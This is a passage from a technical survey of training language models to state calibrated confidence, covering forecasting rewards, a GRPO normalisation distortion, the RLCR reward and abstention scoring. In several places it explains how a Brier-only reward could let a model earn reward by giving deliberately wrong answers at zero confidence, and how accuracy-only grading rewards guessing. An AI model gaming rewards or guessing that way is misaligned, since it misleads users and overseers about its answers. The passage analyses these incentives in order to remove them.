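None of these methods was designed to make the model better at answering, a criticism Tan and colleagues make of both *SaySelf* and *Rewarding Doubt*. *Rewarding Doubt* rewards only the confidence, so the model can learn which kinds of question it is bad at, but the reward doesn't train it to answer them better. *SaySelf* rewards the whole response, but a wrong answer at 0% confidence gets the same reward as a right one at 100%, which could even encourage deliberate mistakes. Leng and colleagues train the answers with a reward for human approval, and they aimed to match the accuracy of ordinary PPO.

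A developer who wanted both better answers and calibrated confidence would have to train for accuracy first, then for calibration, and repeat the calibration training whenever further training changed how often the model was right.

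## Training forecasters on events that are themselves uncertain, 2025

In forecasting, the answer is itself a probability, so better answers and better calibration are not separate goals. A model asked whether a central bank will cut interest rates in March replies "70%", and a proper scoring rule grades the whole reply. Tan and colleagues see a danger that a model trained for question answering with a Brier reward alone could earn reward by being wrong on purpose. A forecasting model can't do this because it has no influence on the event.

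The reward in this training is noisy because each question has only one outcome, so it favors the better forecast only on average. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) gives the example of a die. The best forecast for rolling a six is 1/6. If a six comes up, that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.69, while a forecast of 100% gets a perfect 0. Over many rolls, the 1/6 forecast averages 0.14 and the 100% forecast averages 0.83.

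### A 14-billion-parameter forecaster

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained an open reasoning model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. Traders there buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a forecast of about 60%. The prompt contained the question and news headlines from before a randomly chosen date. The reward was the negative Brier score, and a reply without a readable probability earned −1. The researchers trained on each question only once, in chronological order, because repeating questions after their outcomes were known led to severe overfitting. Later runs added 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from sources such as news articles.

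A 2025 study compared standard GRPO with a version that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, and with ReMax, which subtracts a learned baseline from each reward. Standard GRPO led the model to put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% without the division. Removing the division also caused some replies to switch between English and Chinese or break down into fragments. Penalties for gibberish, stray foreign text and missing explanations made these problems less common.

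The test used 1,265 questions, all with forecast dates after the last training question had resolved. Both trained models in the table learned from all 110,000 questions. A missing forecast counts as 50%.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
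| Market price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Both trained models were better calibrated than o1, a much larger model. Only the ReMax ensemble had a significantly better Brier score than o1, partly because it combined seven forecasts.

GRPO without the division closed about three quarters of the ECE gap between the untrained model and the market, but just over a third of the Brier score gap. Most of the remaining difference is therefore in resolution. Market prices separated likely events from unlikely ones better than the model's forecasts did, presumably because traders knew more than the headlines contained. The forecasts still contained some information that prices lacked. In a simulation with one bet per question, the ReMax ensemble made a profit of $52 on stakes of $433, almost entirely on questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%.

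### How the division distorts a proper score

Turtel and colleagues suspected that dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the large penalties for confident mistakes, which a model needs to learn calibration. Bereket and Leskovec worked out how this happens. All the forecasts in a GRPO group concern the same event, so they share one outcome, and the spread of their rewards depends on that outcome.

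The table's example is an event with a 70% chance of happening and a group of five forecasts, each rewarded with its negative Brier score. GRPO first subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward. The last two columns average over the two outcomes, weighted 0.7 and 0.3.

| Forecast | Reward minus mean, if it happens | Reward minus mean, if it doesn't | Average without division | Average with division |
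|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.14 | +0.26 | −0.02 | −0.74 |
| 60% | −0.05 | +0.15 | +0.01 | −0.18 |
| 70% | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.19 |
| 80% | +0.07 | −0.13 | +0.01 | +0.37 |
| 90% | +0.10 | −0.30 | −0.02 | +0.36 |

If the rewards are not divided by their standard deviation, the honest forecast of 70% does best, and equal errors in either direction are penalised equally. But the standard deviation is 0.086 if the event happens and 0.199 if it doesn't. Dividing by it therefore cuts the relative weight of the less likely outcome by more than half, and training favours forecasts of 80% and 90% over 70%.

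In general, let μ₁ and σ₁ be the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards if the event happens, and μ₀ and σ₀ the same if it doesn't. For a large group, a forecast q with reward r(q, a) has an average advantage of about

(p / σ₁) [r(q, 1) − μ₁] + ((1 − p) / σ₀) [r(q, 0) − μ₀].

Apart from a constant factor, this is what a proper score would give if the chance of the event were not p but

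p̃ = (p / σ₁) / [p / σ₁ + (1 − p) / σ₀].

In the example, p̃ is 84%. The reward still favours an accurate forecast, but of the wrong probability.

The distortion gets worse as training goes on. While the forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 1, σ₁ and σ₀ are equal and p̃ = p. Once they cluster around some value m, the ratio σ₀/σ₁ is close to m/(1 − m). This holds for any smooth proper score, because honesty can be optimal at m only if the two rewards change at rates in that proportion there. It follows that

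p̃ / (1 − p̃) ≈ [p / (1 − p)] × [m / (1 − m)].

If the forecasts cluster at the true probability of 70%, the target is about 84%. When the forecasts reach 84%, the target rises to 93%, and then to 97%. Forecasts keep rising towards certainty for any event with a chance above one half, and keep falling towards zero for any event with a chance below it.

A proper score pushes a forecast harder after a surprising outcome. For forecasts around 70%, the downward push when the event doesn't happen is 7/3 as strong as the upward push when it does. This exactly offsets the downward push being less frequent. After the division, both pushes are equally strong, so the more frequent upward push raises the forecasts on balance.

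Subtracting the mean causes no such problem. In a group of G forecasts, it only multiplies the expected update by (G − 1)/G.

### Training with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on simulated data. They created 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own chance of a "yes", and a minimal model that learned which of 99 probabilities to state for each category. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a particular gene's activity would strongly affect a cell, using results from laboratory experiments. Both tests used the log score as the reward. RLOO, one of the other algorithms, compares each reward with the mean of the others in its group. AUROC measures how well the forecasts rank "yes" cases above "no" cases.

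| Algorithm | Simulated data: ECE | AUROC | Gene experiments: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

On the simulated data, standard GRPO ended up stating 99% for every category with a true chance above one half and 1% for every category below it, as expected from the argument above. The gene result somewhat overstates the practical damage, because Bereket and Leskovec measured the GRPO run at the late checkpoint they had chosen for the other algorithms, although the run's validation reward had begun to fall early. They did this to see where it would settle.

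The problem did not show up in the algorithms' accuracy, measured as the share of forecasts that fell on the correct side of 50%. All four scored 75% on the simulated data and 67% or 68% on the gene data.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, found the same pattern in a much larger model, the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air, which searches the news before forecasting. They trained it with the Brier score and with the log score, each with and without the division. Under both rewards, the division made both scores progressively worse, mainly by harming calibration, while accuracy did not differ significantly. They also extended the formula for p̃ to questions with several possible outcomes. On these questions, the division can flatten forecasts or shift probability between outcomes instead of sharpening the forecasts, although in their runs it made forecasts too extreme.

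A proper reward does not guarantee honesty if the optimizer changes it. The proof that honesty maximizes the expected score applies to the reward as written, and standard GRPO optimizes a different one. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation could also cause problems outside forecasting. When every rollout in a group gives the same answer to a question, they all receive the same grade, so the division could distort the combined reward for answers and confidence proposed in July 2025.

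### Forecasters trained in 2026

Several groups have since trained larger forecasters with scoring-rule rewards. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) report in *Future-as-Label* that training improved Qwen3-32B's Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. The trained model also outperformed Qwen3-235B, which has seven times as many parameters.

The forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, on about 10,000 questions, with the Brier score as the reward and no division. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) reports that the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the best general models in the comparison. These figures are rescaled log scores, on which answering 50% every time earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. The gain means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model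 gave to what actually happened rose from about 65% to 69%. Mantic also tried the log score as the reward but found training less stable, possibly because that score has no lower limit.

In both systems, the model forecasts from material that others have collected. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let the model search the web itself during training, using filters to block information from after the forecast date. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,113 Polymarket questions with a Brier reward. Its ECE fell from 0.185 to 0.128, lower than all four commercial models they tested. The two ECE figures cover different sets of questions because the untrained model gave a forecast on only 79% of the questions.

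Afifi and colleagues emphasize that their model's Brier score of 0.254 narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256. But both models did slightly worse on these questions than answering 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25. The market scored 0.189.

The results from Ye and colleagues are more convincing. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors for all the options in a question, so its values are higher. On questions from March to May 2026, training improved the score from 0.731 to 0.626. Assigning equal probabilities to all options would score 0.771. Training helped mostly with turning evidence into probabilities. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better. Replacing the untrained model's articles with those the trained model had found improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016, whichever model read them.

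### One outcome or an estimated probability

All these systems learn from single outcomes, which two other projects found too noisy. Levy tested the effect of noise on school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, the reward compared the model's number with the correct answer. In the other, it treated the correct answer as a percentage chance and compared the model's number with the result of a random draw at that chance. After 512 problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave the original answer about 75% of the time in the first version and 65% in the second. The noisy reward was therefore no more useful than rewarding only correct formatting, which reached about 67%.

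Models that Levy trained on the outcomes of real events settled on 50% for every question. Training on market prices instead worked much better. In the outcome-based experiments, Levy kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. He wrote in October 2026 that he regretted keeping it and that it had weakened those results. Turtel and colleagues removed the division and succeeded in training on single outcomes, so noise in the outcomes may not fully explain Levy's failure.

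Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, also report that rewards based on single outcomes failed when training models to predict the winners of American football games in progress. They replaced each outcome with the share of past games that teams had won from a similar position, and kept the reward from changing the model's written reasoning. With this reward, a 7-billion-parameter model that stated its forecast directly became as well calibrated as the betting market.

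Estimated probabilities reduce noise, but like the averaged targets used in fine-tuning, they don't reward a model for knowing more than the estimate reflects. A model trained to match market prices gets no credit for knowing something that traders missed, and one trained on average win rates gets no credit for noticing that a quarterback is injured. These estimates also require a market or many similar past cases, which most questions about world events don't have.

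Most of this evidence comes from events that had already happened when the models made their forecasts, so it depends on keeping later information out of the prompts. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* notes that claims that AI matches the best human forecasters mostly rest on such tests, and that professionals were still ahead of individual AI systems on live questions in May 2026. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids the problem by training on about 2,000 new questions a day and updating the model once the outcomes are known.

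It is also unclear how much of the improvement in calibration requires reinforcement learning. A simple curve fitted to an untrained model's past forecasts could correct overconfidence, much as isotonic regression corrected answer frequencies in Hager and colleagues' method. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends comparing the two approaches with the same data, model and computing budget. The curve could lower ECE with little computation, but it could not help a model tell likely events from unlikely ones, which is where the market most outperformed Turtel and colleagues' forecaster.

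## A single reward for correct answers and honest confidence, July 2025

Unlike a forecaster, a model that answers questions can get a perfect Brier score by giving a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence. In July 2025, Damani and colleagues combined the Brier score with the ordinary reward for correct answers, in a method they called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). They proved that a model gets the most reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true chance that it is right.

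### The reward

A model trained with RLCR writes its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of where it might be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1, each between tags. A separate format reward trains it to include all four in that order.

One example from Damani and colleagues asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas and supplies eight paragraphs, none of which gives it. The RLCR model writes that he appeared in French and Italian films and answers "French". In its analysis, it adds that the text never states his nationality, and it gives a confidence of 0.4. The answer counts as wrong because the grader requires an exact match with the reference answer, "Lithuanian-born French". The model learns to predict whether the grader will accept its answer, which isn't always the same as whether the answer is right. A model trained with a correctness-only reward answers "American" and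 expresses no doubt.

With a = 1 for a right answer, a = 0 for a wrong one, and q for the stated confidence, the reward is

R = a − (q − a)².

The answer "French" therefore earned 0 − 0.4² = −0.16. The table compares this reward with its two components.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Correctness-only reward | Brier reward alone | RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 1 | −0.01 | 0.99 |
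| Right | 10% | 1 | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| Wrong | 10% | 0 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Wrong | 90% | 0 | −0.81 | −0.81 |

The Brier reward alone gives the same −0.01 to a right answer at 90% confidence and a wrong one at 10%, while RLCR scores the right answer a full point higher. Under RLCR, a right answer scores between 0 and 1 and a wrong one between −1 and 0, so, as Damani and colleagues point out, a wrong answer can never score higher than a right one.

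### Why the likeliest answer earns the most

A model usually doesn't know whether its answer is right, so what matters is the average reward. Let p be the chance that a given answer is right. The Brier score averages (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as shown earlier, so

E[R] = p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

This gives both parts of the theorem. For any answer, the average reward is highest when q = p, which means stating confidence honestly. The average reward is then p², which increases with p, so the answer most likely to be correct gets the highest reward. Misstating confidence in a less likely answer can't produce a higher average reward, because (q − p)² is never negative.

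For example, a model might choose between an answer with a 60% chance of being right and one with a 30% chance. If it states its confidence honestly, the combined reward averages 0.36 for the first and 0.09 for the second, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence gets 0. Under the Brier reward alone, the averages are −0.24, −0.21 and 0, so the deliberately wrong answer scores highest and the answer most likely to be right scores lowest. The log score can create a similar problem even when combined with the correctness reward, because it has no lower limit.

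RLCR gives a model little incentive to find better answers when it is unlikely to be right. Raising the chance of a right answer from 80% to 90% increases the average RLCR reward by 0.17, but going from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03. A correctness-only reward increases by 0.10 in both cases. In individual rollouts at the same stated confidence q, a right answer gets 2q more reward than a wrong one, which is 1.8 at 90% confidence and 0.2 at 10%.

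The theorem identifies the responses that receive the highest reward, but training may not find them. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* (2026), an article from the researchers' university, overstates the result by describing it as a guarantee that the resulting models are accurate and well calibrated.

### Training and in-domain results

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B separately on two sets of questions. The first was a modified version of HotpotQA, which normally gives each question two paragraphs needed for the answer and eight irrelevant ones. To make some questions uncertain, they removed both needed paragraphs from a third of the 20,000 training questions and one from another third. Every question ended up with eight paragraphs. The second set was 15,000 Big-Math problems with numerical answers, limited to those that an eight-billion-parameter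 Llama model solved at most 70% of the time.

They used GRPO with 32 responses per question and went through the questions once. Following Turtel and colleagues, they did not divide by the group's standard deviation, which avoids the distortion found in forecasting.

The main baseline is the same model trained with a reward for correctness only. That model was not trained to state its confidence, so at test time the researchers added a sentence to its output prompting it for a number. They also trained separate predictors of confidence on its answers. One was a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a classifier with the log loss to predict whether an answer was right. Another was a simple probe on the last layer of the correctness-only model.

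The HotpotQA test used 1,000 questions, each with both paragraphs needed to answer it. The maths figures are averages over grade-school problems (GSM8K), harder competition problems (MATH-500) and unseen Big-Math problems.

| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | Maths: accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
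| Correctness-only reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| The same, with a classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| The same, with a probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 72.9% | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

RLCR cut ECE by about 90% on HotpotQA and 60% on maths compared with correctness-only training. Accuracy was 0.9 points lower on HotpotQA, within the margin of error of about 3 points, and 0.2 points lower on maths.

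The correctness-only model's ECE on HotpotQA equals its error rate, which means it stated close to 100% confidence in nearly every answer. Such confidence can give a low ECE on easy questions. On grade-school maths, the correctness-only model got 91% right and had an ECE of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for RLCR.

RLCR's low ECE on HotpotQA also overstates how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 62% would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.235, not much worse than RLCR's 0.21. RLCR did better on test questions with paragraphs removed, as in training, where its AUROC was 0.80 and its Brier score was 0.19, against 0.247 for a constant confidence. Presumably the model learned to detect missing evidence, which is easier than finding a mistake when all the evidence is present.

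The classifier came close to RLCR on HotpotQA and was better on maths, where it had the same ECE and a much higher AUROC. A classifier trained with the Brier score instead of the log loss gave similar results. If the questions will resemble those in training, the main advantage of RLCR is therefore that it does not require training and running a second seven-billion-parameter model. On unfamiliar questions, RLCR was usually better calibrated than the classifiers.

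One weakness of RLCR on maths was its generic analyses. In one problem, five friends watch some films together and others separately, and the model had to work out how many different films they saw. It answered 71 instead of 63 because it did not subtract some of the films it had counted more than once. In its analysis, the model missed this mistake and discussed whether the wording of the problem was ambiguous. It stated 60% confidence.

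To get more specific analyses, Damani and colleagues had a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, write critiques of 500 solutions, and fine-tuned Qwen on the critiques before RLCR. This raised AUROC on maths from 0.67 to 0.78, matching the classifier, and lowered ECE to 0.08, but it reduced accuracy on other kinds of questions.

They also tried training for accuracy first and confidence afterwards. They took the correctness-only model and applied a Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence, so its answers stayed about as accurate. On HotpotQA, ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC reached only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that the correctness-only model may be a poor starting point because its responses have become less varied, or that learning to answer and learning to judge answers may help each other.

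### Other models and independent reruns

The results on HotpotQA were weaker with other models. On OLMo 2 7B, ECE was 0.38 with the correctness-only reward and 0.09 with RLCR, but AUROC rose only from 0.51 to 0.58. On Qwen3 8B, ECE fell from 0.36 to 0.23 and AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.58. Qwen3's Brier score after RLCR was 0.28, worse than the 0.24 it would have had by stating its average accuracy as its confidence every time. For both models, accuracy with RLCR was within a point of accuracy with correctness-only training.

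Two later groups reran the method as a baseline and found larger gains in AUROC than the original experiment had. In *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model with RLCR on different maths problems. The trained model had an ECE of 0.043 and an AUROC of 0.914 on MATH-500, compared with 0.12 and 0.67 in the original experiment. The group sampled about twice as many responses in training and added a term to keep the responses varied, but other settings differed too, so the reason for the improvement is unclear.

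In *Scaling with Confidence*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen2.5 that also accepts images, using maths, science and logic questions. On similar questions, RLCR had an ECE of 0.109 and an AUROC of 0.751, compared with 0.285 and 0.514 for correctness-only training.

### Is it the reward or the written analysis?

RLCR changes the reward and also has the model write about its uncertainty before stating a numerical confidence. To separate the two effects, Damani and colleagues tested both HotpotQA models with and without the written analysis.

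| Training reward | Written analysis at test time | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Yes | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |
| RLCR | No | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.23 | 113 |
| Correctness-only | Yes | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.35 | 224 |
| Correctness-only | No | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 92 |

Changing the reward improved calibration far more than prompting for an uncertainty analysis. Prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE by 0.03, while changing the reward lowered it by 0.28 even without an analysis.

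The analysis more than doubles the length of the RLCR model's responses, from 113 tokens to 249. Without it, the responses are only slightly longer than the correctness-only model's, and most of the improvement in ECE remains. But the Brier score rises to 0.23, about what the model would get by stating 62% every time. The analysis may therefore help the model tell right answers from wrong ones more than the ECE suggests.

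This experiment removed the analysis only at test time. During training, the RLCR model had written an analysis before every stated confidence, so the results don't show how well RLCR would work if the model never wrote one. *Rewarding Doubt* had already trained informative confidence on trivia questions without an analysis.

Another experiment tested whether the analyses contain useful information. Damani and colleagues trained one set of classifiers on the correctness-only model's responses and another on the RLCR model's responses, with the stated confidence removed. Classifiers with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters predicted correctness better from the RLCR responses, but at seven billion parameters there was little difference. Apparently, smaller classifiers benefit from having a solution's weaknesses written out, while a large enough classifier can detect them without the analysis. The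 comparison is imperfect because the two sets of responses also contain different solutions.

### Choosing among sampled answers

A common way to improve accuracy is to sample several responses to a question and take the most frequent answer, known as majority voting. Stated confidence offers two alternatives. One is to choose the single response with the highest confidence. The other is confidence-weighted voting, which adds up the confidence behind each answer and chooses the answer with the largest total:

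chosen answer = the answer a with the largest Σ qᵢ, summed over the responses i that gave a.

The three rules can disagree. In the example below, a model has given six responses to one question.

| Answer | Times given | Confidence each time | Total confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 30% | 0.9 |
| B | 2 | 60% | 1.2 |
| C | 1 | 80% | 0.8 |

Majority voting chooses A, confidence-weighted voting chooses B, and the highest single confidence belongs to C.

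Damani and colleagues compared these rules using the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA, averaging accuracy over seven datasets. Confidence-weighted voting was the most accurate, and it also beat versions that used the probability of the generated text in place of stated confidence.

Good calibration does not guarantee that confidence will help with this choice. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example in which a model makes two guesses at one question, one of them right, and states 50% confidence in each. It makes three guesses at another question, one of them right, and states 33% for each. The model is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence is lower on the harder question, but that doesn't help choose between the guesses at either question. For the same reason, an AUROC computed over many questions can be high even when confidence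 does not separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

In practice, trained confidence carries some of this information. The same paper used it to choose among a four-billion-parameter model's answers to 100 very hard maths problems, where it worked better than majority voting. Damani and colleagues found that the RLCR model's confidence varied more between different solutions to a question than between repeated analyses of the same solution, so it depends on the solution as well as the question. Because repeated analyses mostly agree, averaging their confidence improved the Brier score only modestly.

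Another test checked whether the model gives high confidence to contradictory answers. If only one answer can be right, the average confidences in the different answers should add up to no more than 100%. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's totals clustered around 100%, but on unfamiliar datasets they were often higher.

Once a model is reasonably well calibrated, calibrating it further may improve confidence-weighted voting very little. Pavlenko and colleagues compared two variants of their training method on MATH-500. One had an ECE of 0.020 and an accuracy of 72.7%, the other an ECE of 0.032 and an accuracy of 75.1%. The more accurate variant did better under this kind of voting, despite its higher ECE. They conclude that at this level of calibration, the quality of the sampled solutions matters most and confidence serves mainly as a tie-breaker.

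Confidence can also determine how many responses to sample. Yang and colleagues add up the confidence behind each answer after every new response. If c₁ is the largest total and c₂ the second largest, they compute

P = ∫₀^0.5 x^c₂ (1 − x)^c₁ dx / ∫₀^1 x^c₂ (1 − x)^c₁ dx,

and stop when P passes a chosen threshold. P is higher the further the leading answer is ahead. With no rival answer, one response at 90% confidence gives P = 0.73, and three that agree at 90% give 0.92. Three that agree at 30% give only 0.73, so the model keeps sampling for longer when it is unsure.

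The paper introduces its own training reward, which combines correctness with a bonus if the model's confidence is on the right side of a threshold and a penalty if it isn't. The table shows how many responses per question each stopping rule needed to match the accuracy of majority voting with 64 responses. The older rule uses the same formula but counts answers and ignores confidence.

| Questions | Majority voting | Stopping rule based on counts | Stopping rule based on confidence |
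|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 64 | 13.7 | 10.9 |
| New text tasks | 64 | 12.9 | 5.2 |
| New tasks with images | 64 | 15.2 | 7.1 |

Most of the saving comes from stopping early, which can be done without confidence. Using confidence reduced the number of responses by a further 20% on familiar questions and by more than half on new ones. The stopping thresholds were set to match the accuracy of majority voting on these same questions, so a user who had to choose a threshold in advance might save less. With the untrained model, the confidence-based rule had little advantage over counting.

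On new text tasks, raising the number of votes to 64 changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points on questions where the stopping rule had ended sampling within four responses. On the remaining questions, the extra votes raised accuracy from 49.0% to 54.5%.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends RLCR so that a single response lists several answers, each with its own confidence. The reward gives credit for correct answers and subtracts a Brier penalty for the confidence stated for each listed answer. When the model lists one answer and only one can be correct, this is the same as the original RLCR reward. Because the answers appear in one response, the model can compare them before stating its confidence in any of them, which it can't do when each answer is sampled separately.

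## Rewarding the choice not to answer, 2025 to 2026

A model trained with RLCR answers every question, even when it states only 5% confidence. Users who overlook the number would be better off with "I don't know". Several groups have therefore studied rewards that make declining worthwhile when an answer is unlikely to be right. These rewards build on a risk threshold, the confidence below which the model should decline.

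### Why developers keep models that guess

Kalai and colleagues, who proved that accuracy-only grading rewards guessing, argue that the problem extends beyond training rewards because developers also use accuracy to choose between models and methods. Developers therefore tend to reject anything that makes a model decline to answer more often, even if it prevents many mistakes.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions about obscure facts.

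| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

In the table, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When the prompt explained that only right answers earn credit, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of the questions and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the table therefore came from declining to answer rather than from less knowledge.

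They also tested a simple way to reduce errors on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers twice and declines to answer if the two answers disagree. This lowered the accuracy of all four models (Gemini's fell from 71% to 61%), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the scoring deducted one point for a wrong answer, the same method raised all four scores.

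### A penalty that depends on the threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule for a chosen risk threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer is right with probability p, its average score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is above t.

At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The figure of 2 in the 2025 paper is a misprint.) An answer with a 60% chance of being right then averages 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should decline. An answer with an 80% chance averages 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. A threshold of 0 gives ordinary accuracy grading, and at a threshold of 0.9 a wrong answer loses 9 points.

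Partial credit for declining has the same effect. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and declining 0.75, a model again scores best by answering only when its chance of being right is above 75%.

Exams such as India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues also suggest stating the penalty in the question and applying it to the benchmarks developers already compete on. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often declines to answer scores best when the penalty is high, and one that rarely declines scores best when it is low. Stating the penalty lets a single model adapt and do best in both cases. Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioral calibration. Evaluators can test it by counting right, wrong and declined answers at each threshold, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

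The four models above had some of this ability in February 2026. With one exception, they declined more often as the stated threshold rose. But without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by declining every question.

### Objections and replies

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations won't disappear as models become more accurate or learn to search the web, because some questions will always be unanswerable. For example, a search for an unlisted birthday finds nothing, but accuracy grading still rewards a guess. Some existing tests penalize false answers, but they rarely appear on the main leaderboards, so a model that does well on them by declining to answer will lose ground on most other tests.

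A harder objection is that almost no one tells a chatbot what threshold to use, and a model could follow stated thresholds perfectly but still guess too much when none is given. Kalai and colleagues concede that questions without a stated penalty are closer to real use. Such questions could also test whether a model can judge for itself how serious a mistake would be. Overstating how many people an elevator can carry, for example, is worse than inventing the meaning of an acronym.

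Grading each answer as right, wrong or declined is also crude. Mistakes differ in seriousness, and a model can hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant. A biography with fifty claims counts as wrong if a single claim is false. Kalai and colleagues accept these limits and defend the rule as a practical improvement on grading with only two categories.

One could instead keep the answers and measure how well calibrated the stated confidence is. Kalai and colleagues object that a model could answer every question wrongly at 0% confidence and have no calibration error. This is a good argument against using ECE alone, but it is weaker against RLCR, which gives such answers a reward of 0, the lowest average an honest model can get.

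### Training one model for every threshold

The same scoring rule can serve as a training reward. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, a group at ByteDance tried this with a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. For each maths problem, they drew a random threshold between 0 and 1, stated the threshold and the penalty in the prompt, and rewarded the response under that rule.

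On problems from the 2024 AIME competition, the model declined to answer about as often whatever threshold the prompt gave. It declined too often at a threshold of 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and still gave some wrong answers at a threshold of 1. The group concludes that random thresholds make the reward too noisy for the model to learn a consistent strategy.

The size of the penalties may have contributed. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 but 99 points at 0.99, and the average penalty over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is infinite. A model that hasn't yet learned to use the threshold therefore does best by declining unless it is certain. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would reduce the largest penalties, but within each group a wrong answer would still be far worse than declining.

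### From thresholds to the RLCR reward

The ByteDance group then had the model state its confidence q and applied the threshold t afterwards, counting an answer as declined if q was below t. This let them compute the reward for every threshold at once and average the results.

They first rescaled the scores to lie between −1 and 1:

- A right answer earns 1.
- Declining earns 2t − 1.
- A wrong answer earns −1.

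The model should still answer when p is above t, because answering then earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which exceeds 2t − 1.

A model with confidence q answers at all thresholds up to q and declines at the rest. If its answer is right, the average reward over all thresholds is

∫₀^q 1 dt + ∫_q^1 (2t − 1) dt = q + (q − q²) = 2q − q².

If its answer is wrong, the first term becomes −q, and the average is

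−q + (q − q²) = −q².

With a as the outcome (1 or 0), both cases fit the formula

2aq − q² = a − (q − a)²,

which is the RLCR reward.

The derivation shows that the RLCR reward is the average score of a model that has users with every possible threshold and answers only those whose threshold is no higher than its stated confidence. The rescaling multiplies the original scores by 2(1 − t) and adds a constant that averages to zero across thresholds, so it gives less weight to high thresholds and limits their large penalties. Other weights lead to other rewards, which Tan and colleagues describe as one general family.

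The ByteDance group tried one alternative that gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. This weighting produces a log score with a capped penalty and a bonus for right answers.

### Results on very hard maths problems

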